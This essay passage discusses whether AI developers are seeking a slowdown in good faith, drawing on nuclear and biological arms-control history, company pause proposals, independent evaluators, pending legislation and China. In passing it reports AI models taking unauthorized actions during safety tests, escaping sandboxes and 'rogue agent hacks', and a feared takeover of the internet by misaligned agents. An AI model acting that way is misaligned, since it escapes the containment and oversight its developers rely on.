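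Christopher Ford, an American arms control official, argued in 2007 that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries only to seek disarmament in good faith, since no country can guarantee that others will sign an agreement. Similarly, someone who promises to look for a job can keep that promise without finding one. Ford's point is fair for any one country, but it is a weaker defence for five nuclear powers when each can use it to point to the other four.

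The nuclear powers' best evidence of good faith is that they have scrapped most of the warheads they had in the 1980s. Their critics reply that nearly all of those cuts were American and Russian, that every nuclear power is now modernising its arsenal, and that the five powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never negotiated disarmament together. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

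No court has settled who is right. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so only those cases went ahead. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three because they ruled that the Marshall Islands hadn't made the dispute clear to those governments before suing.

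The next year, 122 countries without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty that bans them outright. A nuclear state that joins must take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them by an agreed deadline. None has joined, and the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to. A government can therefore support disarmament for half a century without anyone being able to prove that it isn't trying. An AI company could do the same with a slowdown, unless it says in advance what would count as progress.

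### The weapon Nixon gave up alone

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the whole class of weapons. Going first probably helped, since American diplomats could ask other countries to give up weapons the United States was already destroying.

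The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before moving to America, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the convention had no inspectors who could have told them otherwise.

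It isn't clear that America lost anything by stopping its germ weapons program, though opponents of unilateral restraint can point out that the Soviet Union sped up its own. Germs are unreliable weapons, nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack, and an American germ arsenal would mostly have shown poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States.

Nixon gave up something his country could easily do without, but a frontier AI company needs its next model, so his example is a better argument for giving up particular practices that are dangerous and not very valuable. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one candidate for such a practice. Anthropic was testing models with their usual cyber safeguards deliberately removed, and one outside testing environment had internet access because of a setup error. A company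 could insist on physically disconnected machines for such tests without waiting for its rivals, and it would hardly fall behind.

### Good faith for an AI developer

In a 1969 case about dividing up the North Sea bed, the International Court of Justice held that parties with a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful. They fail if they insist on their own position and won't consider changing it. Applied to AI, and with the Soviet experience in mind, good faith would ask a developer to do roughly four things:

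- **Offer terms.** It should say what it would stop doing, who else would have to stop, and what evidence would satisfy it.
- **Accept verification.** It should let outsiders check its conduct now, before any agreement exists, because rivals have no other reason to believe it.
- **Bear costs.** It should give up something that a company with no interest in an agreement would keep.
- **Avoid making agreement harder.** It shouldn't frighten its rivals into speeding up while it asks them to slow down.

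A developer could do all this and still race if the talks failed. Alexander seems to accept a duty of this kind. In the reply to Buterin that Pace quotes, he objects to asking the better side to surrender after it has tried its hardest to "strike a win-win bargain" and failed. So his defence of racing covers only developers who have tried their hardest to reach such a bargain.

### The terms that Amodei and OpenAI have offered

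Amodei uses "pacing the frontier" to mean improving AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He says explicitly that it doesn't mean halting training. His September essay proposes three steps, which needn't happen in order. In the first, companies would give independent evaluators the access that employees have. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

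Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or manipulate anyone well enough to be worth studying. Now he calls the existing models an almost endless gold mine for research, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. That is a strong argument for slowing down, and a stronger one for stopping than he allows, since researchers can study the existing models without building bigger ones.

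In November Amodei added an outline for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, host evaluators and observe a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he also wants the law to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

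In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's outline, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Altman and Brockman say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), and they want every frontier company to make the same commitment.

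One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Like missile counts, a single number is attractive because both sides can understand it. But perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, and later training can make a model a much more capable agent without improving its score. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar mistake in 1972, when they limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and then both added warheads.

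As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, which is a sensible place to start. Until they specify the rest, a rival wouldn't know what accepting their offer would commit it to.

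OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter, which commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with good values that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This promise is bolder than anything in the 2026 proposals, because OpenAI would give up the race to someone else. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve its help, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to think badly of its rivals, as Zarkesh observed of Anthropic.

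### Who should check, and who should set the pace?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the government requires banks to have these supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they fear enormous fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no similar legal requirement or threat of fines to support them.

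Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills and works in the same office for a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books until Enron collapsed.

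Karpf wrote this in September, before the evaluators had started work. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have this access, and that the company could require narrow redactions in their reports but couldn't veto the reports. METR has since published at least one result that is awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was a year ago.

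Evaluators can tell the public things it wouldn't otherwise know, which Soviet and American biologists couldn't do for each other. But they can't stop a training run, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Karpf is right that only a government can fix this. Amodei now agrees, at least, that the law should require evaluators.

More broadly, Karpf thinks the companies shouldn't be setting the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic shares to the public. He thinks Amodei has consistently backed only regulation that helps Anthropic against its competitors, by making them adopt tests it already runs. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable under its existing powers.

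The November outline doesn't fit this charge very well. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Anthropic would be as exposed to those state laws and lawsuits as any other company. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions, although he considers the standards Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

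### How much have the companies given up?

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both paused some work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says that in September, after another escape, it also paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks at Anthropic after two incidents in July. Some teams moved to other work, and each had to meet set security criteria before returning.

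These pauses all followed accidents. A company that pauses after an accident may only be fixing what went wrong, as an airline may when it grounds its planes after a crash, so rivals can't learn much from such pauses about whether the company wants to end the race.

Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence because no incident prompted it, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that include alignment. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

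ABC News reports his argument that six weeks is substantial, since only a few months usually separate the American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. By those figures, Anthropic has risked between a ninth and a quarter of its lead over China, which isn't trivial. But Amodei wrote in September that the world could use an extra year or two, and six weeks is at most a ninth of that. And if METR is right that Anthropic is working at twice last year's speed, a year that included six weeks of no progress would still produce about as much progress as 21 months at the old rate.

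Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, about twice the rise Parekh gives. If investors think a reputation for caution increases sales, the delay helped the business, and Anthropic should find it easy to do more.

### Asking for a slowdown while speeding up

Some of what the companies have done makes an agreement harder to reach. According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, 2026 to sell shares to the public. On June 5 it published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown among frontier companies, though not for a pause of its own. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on every major benchmark. The model had strong safeguards, and Anthropic may have finished it long before, but rivals that had just read the call for a slowdown would still have had to catch up.

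OpenAI has a similar problem. Its September paper, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. The first of the main company goals it lists also includes building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI wants to use that researcher on the alignment problem and keep people involved in the process, but it is what rivals have most reason to fear, because it could turn a small lead into a very large one.

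Almost any new model puts pressure on competitors, so a company can't avoid every step that does so, but it can avoid the worst ones and keep commitments that others might copy. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause because competitors were racing ahead, it gave every other company the same excuse for not pausing.

### Congress and China

The companies can't end the race by themselves. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in Congress in early December (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it comes closest to a legal end to the race. None of them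 has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. On his timetable, most of the act's measures would start too late to prevent that.

Amodei's requests about China, by contrast, would restrain the other side without requiring anything of America. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei wants passed (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), all of which aim to keep advanced chips or chipmaking equipment from China. One of them might still help with an agreement, because inspectors could also use a method for tracing chips to find the big datacentres.

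TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that officials in Beijing called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. He may be right, but negotiations don't usually open with such a claim. President Trump had told reporters that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it ahead.

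China also seems to have little to gain from the offer. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead, and he wants to keep export controls while the two countries talk. The 1946 American plan for international control of the atomic bomb had a similar flaw. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused to accept being left behind in the meantime.

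But an unequal bargain can succeed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the bomb, and almost every other country signed it, partly because they got peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament in return. An American government that wanted to keep its lead could offer China something comparable, such as shared safety research, access to new medicines, or a date to start loosening the chip controls if inspectors found no violations.

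The two governments have begun to talk. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline is a modest achievement, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests a few weeks after setting up theirs in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

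### Should one company stop first?

Alexander objects to stopping alone because Plan C, his fallback if a global pause fails, needs a careful company in the lead, and a company that has stopped won't be there. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander also thinks that telling everyone to stop makes a global pause less likely. Mowshowitz grants that extreme versions of that message could damage Plan C, but doubts that reasonable ones would.

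Alexander defines his opponents as people with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Irving thinks this is a straw man, because a company in his trial pause would have such a plan. It would move its capability staff to other work and resume training if nobody followed. The pause would cover frontier training runs and perhaps smaller capability experiments. The company would write its own definition of the pause, so that it could fit the rules to its existing teams and avoid disrupting other work. It would then invite other companies and countries to help revise the definition until they could adopt it too.

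Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 16% if everyone keeps racing and 5% if the other companies join a lasting pause. If they don't join, a company that pauses for a few months and then resumes loses some of its lead, which raises the risk to 18%. A company that stops for good leaves the race to less careful developers, which raises the risk to 20%.

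| | Risk if others follow | Risk if nobody follows | Chance of others following at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume | 5% | 18% | About 15% |
| Stop for good | 5% | 20% | About 27% |

So someone who puts the chance that others would follow at one in five should favour Irving's pause and oppose a permanent stop. The table assumes that a pause and a permanent stop are equally likely to persuade rivals, which may be wrong. A company that gave up the race for good would make a much bigger impression, while rivals might wait for a pause to end.

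Many people would prefer a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop if the others do, because it looks safer and easier to ask of a company than an immediate halt. The company gives up nothing until its rivals act. Irving denies that a conditional pause is simply easier, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence. Its managers would have to decide whether a rival has really stopped, whether it is hiding a training run, and whether their own halt would change what the rival does next. By contrast, they know how to carry out an instruction to stop a particular training run on Monday.

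Irving's own pause has this difficulty too, since the company must eventually judge whether anyone else has also paused. But while the company is unsure about its rivals, it stays stopped and its managers have to make a case for starting again, whereas a company with a conditional pledge keeps training.

Vitalik Buterin would want the invitation to reach well beyond a few American companies. He thinks people in AI around San Francisco have stopped trying to build a large coalition and now try to win with a small one, and he has some sympathy for the Chinese developers who release their models for anyone to use. Even people who don't share that sympathy have a practical reason to include those developers, because a pause that leaves out developers a few months behind will last only until they catch up.

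Anthropic's current delay already shares several features with Irving's pause. The company postponed a training run on its own terms, moved capability staff to safety work and kept the right to resume. But it has made the restart depend on its own safety progress, not on what its rivals do. If Anthropic announced before January what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would have to do to keep the run on hold, those rivals would have an offer to accept or refuse.
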